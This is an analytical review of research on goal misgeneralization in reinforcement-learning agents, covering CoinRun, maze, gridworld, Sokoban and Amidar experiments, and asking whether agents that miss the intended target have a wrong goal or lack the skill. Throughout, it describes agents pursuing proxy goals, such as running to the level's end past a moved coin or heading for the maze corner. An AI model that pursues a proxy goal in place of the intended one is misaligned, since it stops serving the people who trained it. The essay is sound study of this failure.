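The defenders' best evidence that the skill generalizes comes from ordinary CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place. Langosco and colleagues required diverse training so that their agents couldn't rely on memorized routes, and Hilton and colleagues measured how much diversity that takes. They trained two networks on each of several numbers of levels, then tested every network on 10,000 samples from its training levels and 10,000 unseen levels.

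| Training levels | Training levels completed (two networks) | Unseen levels completed (two networks) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.96%, 99.97% | 61.81%, 64.13% |
| 1,000 | 99.67%, 99.70% | 74.93%, 73.46% |
| 10,000 | 99.47%, 99.39% | 97.53%, 97.44% |
| 100,000 | 99.57%, 99.37% | 99.25%, 99.35% |

With 100 training levels, the networks were almost perfect on those levels but completed only a little over 60% of unseen ones. One network's estimate of its success rose smoothly as it moved through a level, and the features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues took this to mean that the network had memorized how many time steps remained. Since these networks still completed most unseen levels, doing so is weak evidence that capabilities generalize. Only networks trained on far more varied levels performed nearly as well on unseen levels as on their training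 levels.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found substantial overfitting in CoinRun with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. The agents in the coin experiments trained on 100,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues don't say whether their test levels came from seeds outside that set, but this probably makes little difference because the gap in the last row of the table is less than half a percentage point. Langosco's agents may well have completed fewer levels than the agents in the table, which had the velocity squares to help them.

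The agent completes more than 99% of levels it has never seen, which it couldn't do by memorizing a route, so it is generalizing in the ordinary sense of the word. The sceptic can accept this, because the narrow hypothesis predicts the same result.

A high score on unseen levels doesn't rule out another kind of memorization. Hilton and colleagues point out that CoinRun randomizes only the layout of each level. The game has a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules of movement, and the early layers of their network seemed to consist mostly of memorized colour combinations that pick out these patterns. An agent can therefore be good at crossing new arrangements of saws and platforms while having memorized what a saw looks like, and testing it on unseen levels can't reveal this because they contain the same saws.

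Using unseen levels to support the contrast between capabilities and goals has a further problem. When the coin is at the end of an unseen level, an agent that gets to the end alive also gets the coin. An agent that completes 99% of such levels therefore achieves the intended goal on 99% of them, so by this standard its goal generalizes as well as its skill. The goal fails only when the researchers change the distribution by moving the coin. If the skill is also judged under that change, its success on unseen levels no longer counts, and the only remaining evidence that it generalizes is that a coin in an unfamiliar place didn't noticeably disturb the agent's play.

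## Does the agent have the skill that the intended goal requires?

An agent that still acts competently after the target moves has kept the skill it needs for the proxy goal, but the intended goal may require a different skill. For example, if a mouse reaches the upper right corner of every maze, we still don't know whether it could reach cheese at the end of a side passage if it tried.

Suppose the mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner finds its way by ruling out dead ends. Cheese at a random spot is often in a dead end, so this method would rule out the passage the mouse needs. To reach the cheese, the mouse's network would have to locate it in the image, treat its square as the destination, and find a route to a destination that changes from maze to maze. Another network might already contain a general route-finder with the corner set as the destination, and would only need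 that destination changed.

### The quick-tuning definition

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the agent acts in a goal-directed way and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. If it isn't, they count the case as a failure of capability, even if the agent seems to act purposefully.

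An agent that ignores the cheese never displays the skill of reaching it, so the definition has to count skills that an agent has but doesn't use. Shah and colleagues say that a model is capable of a task in a setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's instructions, or fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small amount of new data. They call this definition of capability provisional.

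For the corner-only mouse, the task is to reach the cheese in mazes where the cheese is placed at random. Suppose an untrained network needs 50 million time steps of practice in such mazes to reach the cheese reliably. If the corner-only network needs 1 million, it already had most of the skill, and its trips to the corner were goal misgeneralization. If it needs 45 million, it had very little of the skill, and by this definition its trips to the corner were capability misgeneralization, even if it never took a wrong turn on the way.

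The researchers call it "a thorny question" how much tuning counts as quick. They illustrate it with an assistant that books flights by weighting three features: cost, number of stops, and whether any flight is at night. Here they take quick tuning to mean changing the three weights by hand. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive trip, because someone can put all the weight on cost, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would take a feature it doesn't have. Similarly, the mouse's capability depends on whether anything in its network represents the cheese.

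Some agents meet the definition without much doubt. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. But it still collected some apples, so it plainly had the skill that the intended goal required.

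The corner-only mouse shows no such sign, and CoinRun gives only partial evidence. In Shah and colleagues' videos of their own version of the coin experiment, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles after the coin is moved. Reaching the moved coin requires dodging, but it may also require turning back or jumping to a ledge that the agent could otherwise run past.

### Agents trained with a more varied target

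Goal misgeneralization fell steeply when 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, which suggests that the missing skill is easy to learn. However, the agent still had a good deal of practice. The 2% amounted to 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, and if those levels took up 2% of the training, the agent spent about 4 million time steps on them.

The reward for learning to seek those coins was also small. If an agent that runs to the end misses two in five of the displaced coins, it loses 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, of the available reward by ignoring coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the proxy goal can lose reward, and let ε be how far below the maximum reward training may stop, with rewards scaled to lie between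 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. The theorem shows only that training may produce such a policy, and in the CoinRun runs with 2% random coins, training mostly produced better ones.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position instead of the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. In each training level, they placed the coin at random 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. The trained agents collected coins anywhere in a level, so the skill of reaching a coin carried over to positions that never occurred in training.

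The maze agent was much slower than the CoinRun agent to stop using location as its proxy, and did so only when the cheese region was quite large. The difference may come from what each agent sees. CoinRun shows only the agent's surroundings, so a coin 80% of the way through the level, with no wall in view, looks much like a coin at 40%. The maze agent sees the whole maze, and the upper right corner is always in the same part of the picture. It also has less reward to gain from changing, since it can head for the corner and look for the cheese when it gets close.

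The smallest regions are the most informative about the corner-only mouse. The networks for the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions ignored distant cheese. From 3 × 3 upwards, the networks went after it at least some of the time, so Mini and colleagues could study what drew them to it. The corner-only network may be able to reach distant cheese but not use that skill, or it may never have developed the skill, since the reward never required it to find the cheese.

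These results don't show which of the two possibilities is true, because each agent was a new network trained from scratch. The agent that saw random coins in 2% of its levels could have learned to reach them during that training. Its success shows that this kind of network can learn the skill from a small share of such levels, but not that the agent trained only with coins at the end already had it. The definition is about a particular trained network, so testing whether that network has the skill requires tuning it.

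A reader of the 2021 account of the coin experiments noticed that capability failures became more frequent as the share of levels with randomly placed coins grew, which supports the sceptic. The reader suggested that an agent might learn that it has to do more than go right before it becomes competent at the extra task. If that is correct, seeking coins is harder than running to the end, and an agent that can run to the end may not be able to seek coins.

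### Tuning an agent that already exists

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) come close to the test that the definition requires, using the game *CoinRun*. They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. On 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time.

Their other agent also began on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins without receiving any reward. An algorithm compared pictures from the new levels with pictures from the old ones and produced two guesses about what had been rewarded, which were in effect reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could pick the correct guess by looking at a typical picture for each. The agent then trained for 100,000 time steps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen guess as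 its reward, and afterwards got the coin 71.70% of the time.

This extra training was 1/2,000 as long as the standard agent's original training, but it closed about 30% of the gap between the standard agent's score and a perfect one. In one level, the standard agent left the coin behind and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the tuned agent went back for the coin. So an agent trained to run right seems to need only a little practice before it can turn round and fetch a coin, as we would expect if it already had most of the skill.

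One reason for caution is that Armstrong and colleagues, who wanted to show that their algorithm could correct the goal, didn't train a network from scratch for the same 100,000 steps as a comparison. A score of 71.70% also may not count as doing the task well, especially since a policy that always moves right and jumps at random got the coin 55.50% of the time. The tuned agent learned from an inferred reward, and might have scored higher with the true one. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others can't easily check the result.

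In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) also resumed training an existing maze agent, but on the original mazes. They paused a 75-million-step training run two-thirds of the way through and ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random. They then had the language model GPT-4 choose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. They built a new reward from these choices and used it for the rest of the training, with the cheese back in its usual region.

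The agent did better in mazes with random cheese for most region sizes above 1, and the largest gain was at size 4. With a region of size 1, the new reward didn't help. This failure is weak evidence about the corner-only network's skill, because the cheese was in the corner in every maze on which it resumed training. Nait El Barj and Sautory say that the behaviour can't be corrected in this case without changing the training mazes or the network's design. It would also be a stretch to call 25 million further steps "quick".

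Mini and colleagues redirected a maze network without further training, much as Shah and colleagues changed the flight assistant's weights by hand. Using the network for the 5 × 5 region, they removed the cheese from the maze and raised one of the 32,768 numbers that the network computes at a middle layer, at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often went to that square. A network that responds this way must already contain much of a route-finder whose destination can be changed.

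The edits gave the researchers only partial control over the mouse. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels that tracked the cheese. At 0.695, the mouse has only a 2.6% chance of walking a ten-move path without deviating, although it can still recover if it strays. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit.

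These retargeting results are good evidence that the 5 × 5 network had much of the skill that the intended goal requires. They don't settle whether the corner-only network had it, since that network may have no channels that track cheese. Neither these results nor a successful fine-tuning test on relocated coins would measure S(p′), the agent's success rate on unfamiliar kinds of level.

### Whether the agent can recognize a displaced coin

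An agent can't fetch a coin it doesn't recognize. Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". They offer this as an example of goal misgeneralization, but it sounds at least as much like a failure of perception.

In 2021, the team used tools published by Hilton and colleagues to look for activity in the network that detects the coin. From a sample of game pictures, these tools extract a small number of features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular things on the screen. When the pictures came from ordinary levels, one feature clearly responded to coins. When they came from levels with randomly placed coins, several features responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of them seemed to detect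 a coin regardless of its surroundings.

The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but that how it detected coins depended on context. This fits what it had to learn, because if a coin always stands beside the final wall, a network that detects only coins beside a wall earns as much reward as one that detects all coins. But the analysis is limited because its features depend on the sample of pictures. Moving the coins changes the sample, so the method could divide up the network's activity differently even if the network still detected every coin.

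The team also used the tools to see which parts of a picture raised the critic's estimate of future reward. In ordinary levels the coin seemed to raise it, but a displaced coin generally did not. The network may not have recognized the displaced coin, or it may have recognized the coin but no longer treated it as a sign of reward.

Three experiments compared the coins an agent gets with the coins it would get by accident.

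| Experiment | Accidental rate | Result for the agent trained with the coin at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | A policy that treats the coin as invisible | Slightly less goal misgeneralization than for that policy |
| Shah and colleagues | The same agent with the coin made invisible | Nearly identical reward with and without a visible coin |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A policy that moves right and jumps at random | 59.13% of coins, against 55.50% |

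Langosco and colleagues' result suggests that a visible coin has a small effect on the agent, whereas Shah and colleagues' result suggests that it has almost none. Shah and colleagues used different agents, which had memory and were trained with another algorithm on a pool of about 100 million levels. These differences may have made their agents less responsive to coins.

The results may not conflict. Shah and colleagues averaged the reward over 1,000 episodes. If each condition had 1,000 episodes in total, and the agent got the coin about half the time, chance could hide a difference of around 4 percentage points. The two papers also used different measures. Langosco and colleagues' lower count of goal misgeneralization probably means that the agent picked up extra coins, but the count would also fall if a coin in an odd place made the agent die more often.

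Armstrong and colleagues used 50,000 levels, so the gap they found is too large to be chance. They think it plausible that their standard agent got more coins simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so survived long enough to run into more coins. Shah and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the agent is equally skilled whether or not the coin is visible.

An invisible-target baseline can show that the agent collects no more coins when they are visible, but not why. An agent that fails to recognize displaced coins and one that recognizes them but doesn't pursue them would both match the baseline.

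### A fault of perception or of goal

Failing to recognize the coin is arguably a failure of capability. The flight assistant can't choose trips by their daytime flights because it lacks the feature, and an agent without a detector for displaced coins is in much the same position. If a robot's camera was broken and it left a cup on the table as a result, we wouldn't conclude that it had the wrong goal.

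The comparison with a broken camera isn't quite fair, though, because the coin is in plain view and the agent's network processes the whole picture well enough to avoid saws. The agent has no reason to treat a coin without a wall as its target. Training rewarded it for reaching a coin at the end of a level, and it learned to use the end of the level to identify its target. On this view, learning the wrong goal means learning to identify the target by the wrong features.

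Sometimes poor perception is clearly part of the explanation. In the line-and-gem maze, an agent can't prefer colour to shape unless it can make out the shapes, and it sees the game at only 64 × 64 pixels. The follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used objects redesigned so that the agent can see their shapes.

In the maze network for the 5 × 5 region, perception and goal are hard to separate even with access to the network's internal activity. Mini and colleagues recorded this activity with and without the cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity while it was choosing moves. This made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They had intended to weaken its pursuit of cheese, but in many mazes the edit had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. They concluded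 that the edit probably removed the network's ability to detect cheese at that location.

Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict whether the mouse would go for it, even after they controlled for the number of steps along the corridors. If the mouse were simply planning a route to the cheese, only the number of steps should matter. Instead, cheese just behind a wall attracts the mouse more than the path length would justify, which suggests that part of its apparent pursuit of the cheese is a response to seeing it nearby.

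With the quick-tuning definition, we don't have to decide where perception ends and the goal begins. If training on a few displaced coins is enough to make the agent seek coins everywhere, it was already capable and failed because of its goal, whatever its features looked like before the tuning. If it needs long training to build a coin detector, it lacked a capability that the intended goal requires. Armstrong and colleagues' result makes it more likely that the CoinRun agent was capable. There is much less reason to assume this about the mouse that always found its cheese in the corner.

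## What happens to the skill when layouts, dynamics or visuals change

An agent that can fetch a relocated coin might still fall into a chasm slightly wider than any in its training levels. Testing this requires changing something the jump depends on. Several groups have made such changes, mostly in other games and often without aiming to study goal misgeneralization. Their results are easiest to interpret when the agent's intended goal is still clear after the change and there is independent evidence of how hard the new conditions are.

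### Changes to what the agent sees

The two groups that ran the best-known goal misgeneralization experiments also demonstrated capability misgeneralization by changing what their agents saw. Shah and colleagues turned their sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, and the agent then got stuck near the top of the map. Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of their agent's images and labelled the result "Capability failure" in their slides. Neither group gave a success rate for these tests.

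To demonstrate a wrong goal, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner bot, and Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. We therefore see skill survive a change that hardly affects it and break down under one that does. In the same slides, Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which "capabilities generalize OOD" (out of distribution). New coin positions and new contrast are both out of distribution, so their demonstrations suggest that whether capabilities generalize depends on the kind of change.

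We can't tell from these two failures how fragile the agents were, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. Turning the view upside down is a drastic change. If it made things below the agent appear above it, the agent may have kept moving away from its target until it reached the edge of the map. In that case it could still steer, but it had false information about where the target was. A change in contrast can range from barely visible to so strong that saws disappear into the background and nobody could avoid them. Success rates at several strengths would show how much change the skill can withstand.

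The effect of contrast is unsurprising. Hilton and colleagues thought that the early layers of their CoinRun network consisted mostly of memorized colour combinations, and changing the contrast alters those combinations across the whole picture.

### Longer episodes and changed circumstances

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the episode length. The 14 × 14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. When a monster meets an agent with a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. Each turn, a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent can't simply outrun it.

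The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. For each length, they discarded the best and worst runs and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, while the 25-step agents kept collecting them.

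The 25-step agents could clearly still walk to the things they were after. But a longer episode doesn't change how the agents move or what a shield looks like. A board without monsters is also easier to cross, and it can't test dodging monsters, which Shah and colleagues list among the agents' capabilities.

The comparison between agents trained on 100 steps and agents trained on 200 steps is cleaner because their goals did not differ. In episodes twice as long as any in their training, the agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the others. The extra time did not harm their skill, perhaps because the board looked much the same after 150 steps as after 90.

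In another of their games, Tree Gridworld, the agent's own success changes its circumstances. It earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent learns continuously, without the board ever being reset, so as it gets better at chopping it usually strips the board bare. The researchers measured its "affinity" for trees as

a = (ρ_agent − ρ_random) / (ρ_greedy − ρ_random),

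where each ρ is a policy's average return over an episode. A random policy scores 0, and one that always chops as fast as it can scores 1. They calculated this separately for boards with one to ten trees, on which felled trees reappeared immediately.

At its early peak, the agent had a clear affinity for trees even when only one to three remained, so its skill extended to nearly empty boards. Later, its affinity on those boards fell to almost zero, although it still chopped readily when there were seven or more trees. It had presumably learned to leave the last trees alone rather than forgotten how to chop them. A score based on behavior can fall for either reason, even when chopping works the same way as before.

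### Following a partner in larger worlds

The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a misleading bot came from an earlier paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Its developers wanted an agent that could learn a route from an expert and then repeat it alone. Whenever the agent was doing well in training, an automatic procedure widened the range of conditions, including the size and bumpiness of the world, its obstacles, and the speed and reliability of the expert bot.

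To measure what the agent learned from the bot, the developers compared its scores with the bot present throughout (A_full), absent throughout (A_solo) and present for only the first half of the episode (A_half). They expressed the differences as shares of the expert's own score, E:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that can only follow the expert scores about 0.75, because it matches the expert while the expert is present and earns nothing afterwards. The trained agent scored 0.85 in empty 32 × 32 metre worlds, larger than any it had trained in, with four spheres. If it followed perfectly and would have earned nothing without ever seeing a demonstration, that score means it earned about 40% of what the expert would have earned in the second half, after the expert left.

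The developers also tested the agent on a wide range of worlds, going up to 20% beyond the training extremes where they could. The expert was present for the first 900 steps and absent for the next 900. The developers divided the agent's total score by the expert's, so perfect following without memory would give 1, and perfect following with perfect memory would give 2. The expert always took the correct route, so following it was the same as visiting the spheres in the right order, which in effect made these tests capability controls.

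The agent followed the expert and remembered the route across most of the range, including in some worlds outside its training distribution. Obstacle density made little difference until it was well beyond the training range. The score fell gradually as worlds became larger and bumpier, with size mattering most. When terrain and obstacles were both beyond the training range, the score dropped below 1. The developers say the agent could still follow almost perfectly in those worlds but no longer remembered the route. They suspect it needed more training and a larger memory, because the expert takes longer to demonstrate the full circuit in a larger world.

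The agent also coped with an expert that sometimes moved at random, which it had never seen in training. It could work out and remember the best route until more than 30% of the expert's movements were random, and could still follow successfully at 50%. So the navigation skill survived some new conditions, and it lasted longer than the memory the agent needed to navigate alone.

This gives Shah and colleagues' anti-expert experiment an advantage over the coin experiments. Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds of 32 × 32 metres, with obstacles and five spheres. They paired it in turn with an expert, a random bot and an anti-expert that always went to a wrong sphere next, using 100 random seeds for each pairing. They report that with the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. With the anti-expert, it kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it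 received its past rewards as an observation and could in principle have noticed the penalties.

If the agent was trained as the earlier paper describes, these worlds were larger than any in its training. The run with the expert is then a control that tests whether the agent's capabilities generalize to a new layout, and the run with the anti-expert tests its goal under the same change. In CoinRun, by contrast, the levels with relocated coins had ordinary platforms and saws.

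If the agent only has to keep up with the bot guiding it and get over the next obstacle, a 32-metre world may be little different from a 25-metre one. The earlier results support this, since the agent's ability to follow carried over to larger worlds but its memory did not. A bigger world may be almost as irrelevant to the agent's skill as moving the coin is to jumping. Unfamiliar kinds of obstacle would have been a harder test.

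The developers had already seen the agent follow a bot along a wrong route. In one episode, the bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then a wrong one, and the agent kept following it. In another, the bot demonstrated a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent continued along that route alone. They presented this as evidence that the agent was learning from the bot. The second episode shows more skill, because the agent had to remember the route and find its way without help.

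### Layouts the agent has to solve alone

An agent without a guide depends much more on the levels it has trained on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels of CoinRun and of RandomMazes, a game in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 grid of squares around it. The table gives the percentage of levels completed by the maze agents and by the CoinRun agents that used IMPALA-CNN, one of several network designs tested.

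| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, unseen levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

With 16,000 training levels, the gap between performance on training and unseen levels had almost closed in CoinRun, but the maze agents still failed about one unseen maze in eight. They needed 64,000 mazes to reduce the gap to about 1 percentage point. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, which should be enough by either standard, although their mouse saw the whole maze and played a somewhat different game.

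The unseen levels came from the usual generator, so the figures measure S(p), the success rate on familiar kinds of level. They are the right baseline for measuring a loss of skill elsewhere. Suppose an agent trained on 1,000 mazes completes 65% of mazes built in some new style. It completed 68.1% of unseen mazes in the old style, so the change of style lowered its success rate by about 3 points. Comparing the 65% with the 92.1% of training mazes that it completed would greatly overstate the loss, because most of that gap was already present on unseen mazes in the old style.

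Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues describe a study by Justesen and colleagues (2018) that used different difficulty settings for training and testing. The agents regularly overfitted to their training distribution, and their performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

CoinRun can be used for the same kind of test. Its original generator gives each level a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes agents that trained on 500 levels and then moved to harder ones with new enemies. Each agent had a learned model of the game that could redraw what was on the screen. Of the methods compared, only the paper's own method produced pictures that included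 the new enemies. An agent whose model omits an enemy seems unlikely to avoid it reliably, but the pictures are only indirect evidence of how well the agent plays.

#### A small change to an Atari game

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger loss of skill. They used Amidar, an Atari game resembling Pac-Man, in which the player earns points by covering each line segment of a board for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The game always starts the same way, and the enemies move on a fixed schedule. After training an agent, the researchers made small changes to the board. They moved the player's starting point, filled in up to four segments in advance, added a segment, removed enemies, or shifted one enemy along its path. The agent still earned points in the same way, so there was no obvious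 rival goal.

Moving the start and filling in segments hurt the agent's performance the most. The agent mostly stood still and often ended the episode without covering any segments. In one example, filling in one segment cut its reward to roughly a tenth, even though this left less of the board to cover.

The researchers also trained a new agent on each kind of changed board, which gives some idea of how hard the boards were. The agent trained with random starting points earned 90% as much as the original agent did on the original board, and the one trained with filled segments earned 77%. These boards were playable, so the original agent's collapse on them was a loss of skill. The comparison doesn't work for boards with missing enemies, where the new agent earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so something probably went wrong in that agent's training.

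Witty and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean earning nearly as much reward as possible in states that could never have occurred in training. A CoinRun level with a coin in the middle is such a state, but an agent that runs skilfully past the coin doesn't meet their definition because it misses the reward. They could use reward to measure skill in Amidar because an agent that stands still isn't competently pursuing anything. In CoinRun, low reward could mean either that the agent lacks skill or that it is skilfully pursuing a different goal.

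The Amidar agents trained on one board with one starting point, which was an obvious weakness. When the researchers began each training episode with 50 random actions, the agent scored almost twice as high on the changed boards. Even this is far less variety than 100,000 generated levels provide. The collapse is therefore a poor guide to how a CoinRun agent would handle new platforms, but it shows that a high score can be weak evidence of skill under conditions that never varied in training.

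The maze results are a milder reason for caution. When Mini and colleagues steered a network by editing its internal activity, their control weakened as the mazes got larger. Longer paths offer more chances for a mistake, but that alone wouldn't lower their measure, which averages the probabilities of the correct moves. The individual moves must have become less reliable. This happened within the maze generator's ordinary range of layouts, although a network with edited activity may not behave like an untouched one.

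#### Larger puzzles and extra boxes

The best evidence that skill can carry over to an unfamiliar layout comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with 10 × 10 squares and four boxes. The network has memory, and most of its calculations are the same for every square of the board.

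The network's last layer accepts only boards of 10 × 10 squares, so the unmodified agent can't play larger levels. The researchers replaced this layer with probes, which are simple models that read the planned moves from the network's internal activity. The modified network solved levels much larger than its training levels, including one of 13 × 17 squares. For large levels, the researchers raised the time limit from 120 steps to 1,000.

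The agent probably kept its skill by the quick-tuning definition, since fitting a few simple probes takes far less work than learning Sokoban from scratch. On a stricter view, only part of the agent generalized, and the researchers supplied the rest. This question doesn't come up in CoinRun or the mazes, because the picture is always the same size.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Guez and colleagues (2019) that a network of this type, trained with four boxes, could solve levels with more. The 2025 paper adds examples of the network forming plans in levels with five and six boxes. It attributes this to the network searching for routes between boxes and targets, since the same search can continue when there are more of them. The examples illustrate how the skill might carry over, but they don't give a success rate.

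An extra box also tests the goal. In training, "put four boxes on targets" earned the same reward as "put every box on a target", so an agent could place four boxes competently and ignore the fifth. If the agent solves the whole level, both its skill and its goal must have carried over, but if it left one box behind, researchers would have to find out whether it couldn't move that box or never tried.

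### Changes to how the world works

There is much less evidence about dynamics. *Toybox* (2019), which introduces software for altering Atari games, describes one such test in Amidar. The enemies normally follow a set list of positions, so an enemy that is moved just jumps back to the next position on its list. The researchers instead made each enemy's movement depend on its current position. The agent progressed easily while the enemies were far away, but had fewer chances to earn points as they closed in.

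It isn't clear that the agent lost any skill. Enemies that close in may simply make the game harder, and a newly trained agent might have had the same trouble. The researchers say they designed their examples to show what the software could do, not to answer any particular research question.

Witty and colleagues also changed the rule for the enemies' movement, but they retrained the last layers of their agents for 25 million steps before measuring the results. They regard a change in dynamics as a different kind of problem, because it can change which action is best. A new movement rule makes the agent's old knowledge of how enemies move wrong, whereas filling in a segment of the board leaves that knowledge correct.

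Memory matters to whether a CoinRun agent could cope with a weaker jump. Langosco and colleagues' agents have no memory, so they can't notice that their last jump fell short and adjust the next one, as Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents, which do have memory, perhaps could. An agent without memory could still succeed if it habitually jumped with room to spare or always took off from the very edge. But it could also understand jumping perfectly well and still fall into the first wide chasm, because it had no way to discover that its jump was weaker. If such an agent failed, it would therefore be hard to blame poor understanding, but success would be good evidence of out-of-distribution capability.

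Of these changes, only CoinRun's permeable wall altered the effect of the agent's movements in a platform game, and passing that wall takes almost no skill.

### How far the skill is likely to carry

Agents coped best with new conditions when the same feature had already varied during training. The sphere-visiting agent trained in worlds of many sizes and could follow a guide through larger ones. The Amidar agent had always started from the same place and hardly moved when it started elsewhere. The agents that failed with an upside-down view or altered contrast had probably never seen either during training.

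These agents differed in many other ways, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* supports it with a direct comparison. In complex worlds, agents trained without varied conditions hardly learned the task. Agents trained with varied conditions that weren't adjusted to their progress matched the best agent only on some tasks.

Most of this evidence is too old to show what AI systems in general can do today. The Amidar and early CoinRun results are from 2018 and 2019, and even the 2024 Sokoban network has only 1.29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. The agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments were similar, including a maze network with 3.5 million parameters, so the older results are still a reasonable guide to what those agents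 could do.

The CoinRun agent trained on widely varied layouts, so it would probably manage somewhat longer levels or slightly denser obstacles, but die more often as levels differed more from its training levels. New artwork would probably be riskier, because the generator uses only a handful of visual patterns and a change of contrast was enough to produce a failure. A weaker jump would probably be the greatest risk, since every jump in training had the same strength.

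## Can behaviour alone tell a wrong goal from a failed skill?

Suppose researchers weakened the CoinRun agent's jump and the agent stopped reaching the end of the level. It might be unable to get there, or it might now be pursuing a different goal. Most people would judge by watching how it moved in a few episodes. That judgement also requires assumptions about what goals the agent could have and how it could fail, which can't come from its movements alone.

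### One path, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer can work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer p and R from it.

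In the maze experiments, R corresponds to the mouse's goal and p to its skill. The mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner. In a test maze, the path forks, with one branch leading to the corner and the other to the cheese, and the mouse goes to the corner. Each of the following pairs of R and p produces this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest route to the rewarded thing | Reaching the corner | The goal |
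| Assumes the cheese is in the corner and takes the shortest route there | Reaching the cheese | The skill |
| Makes the mouse's actual moves, whatever the reward | None | Nothing, since the mouse wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each move the mouse actually makes | Nothing, since every move is the best available |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each move the mouse actually makes | Everything, since every move is the worst available |

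A mouse that wants to reach the corner and a mouse that wants the cheese but wrongly assumes it is in the corner take the same path in every maze. Testing them with the cheese in many more places would not show which mouse has the wrong goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner outputs the policy whatever reward function it is given. So even an observer who knows exactly what the mouse would do in every situation can't rule out any goal from that alone.

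The ambiguity is milder when observers know that an agent plans perfectly, because they can separate rival goals by watching it in enough different environments. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this case, since "reach the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour until someone moves the coin. But moving the coin identifies the goal only if we assume that the agent is competent. If we attribute the goal "go right" to the agent because it is good at going right, we can't also count that success as independent evidence of skill.

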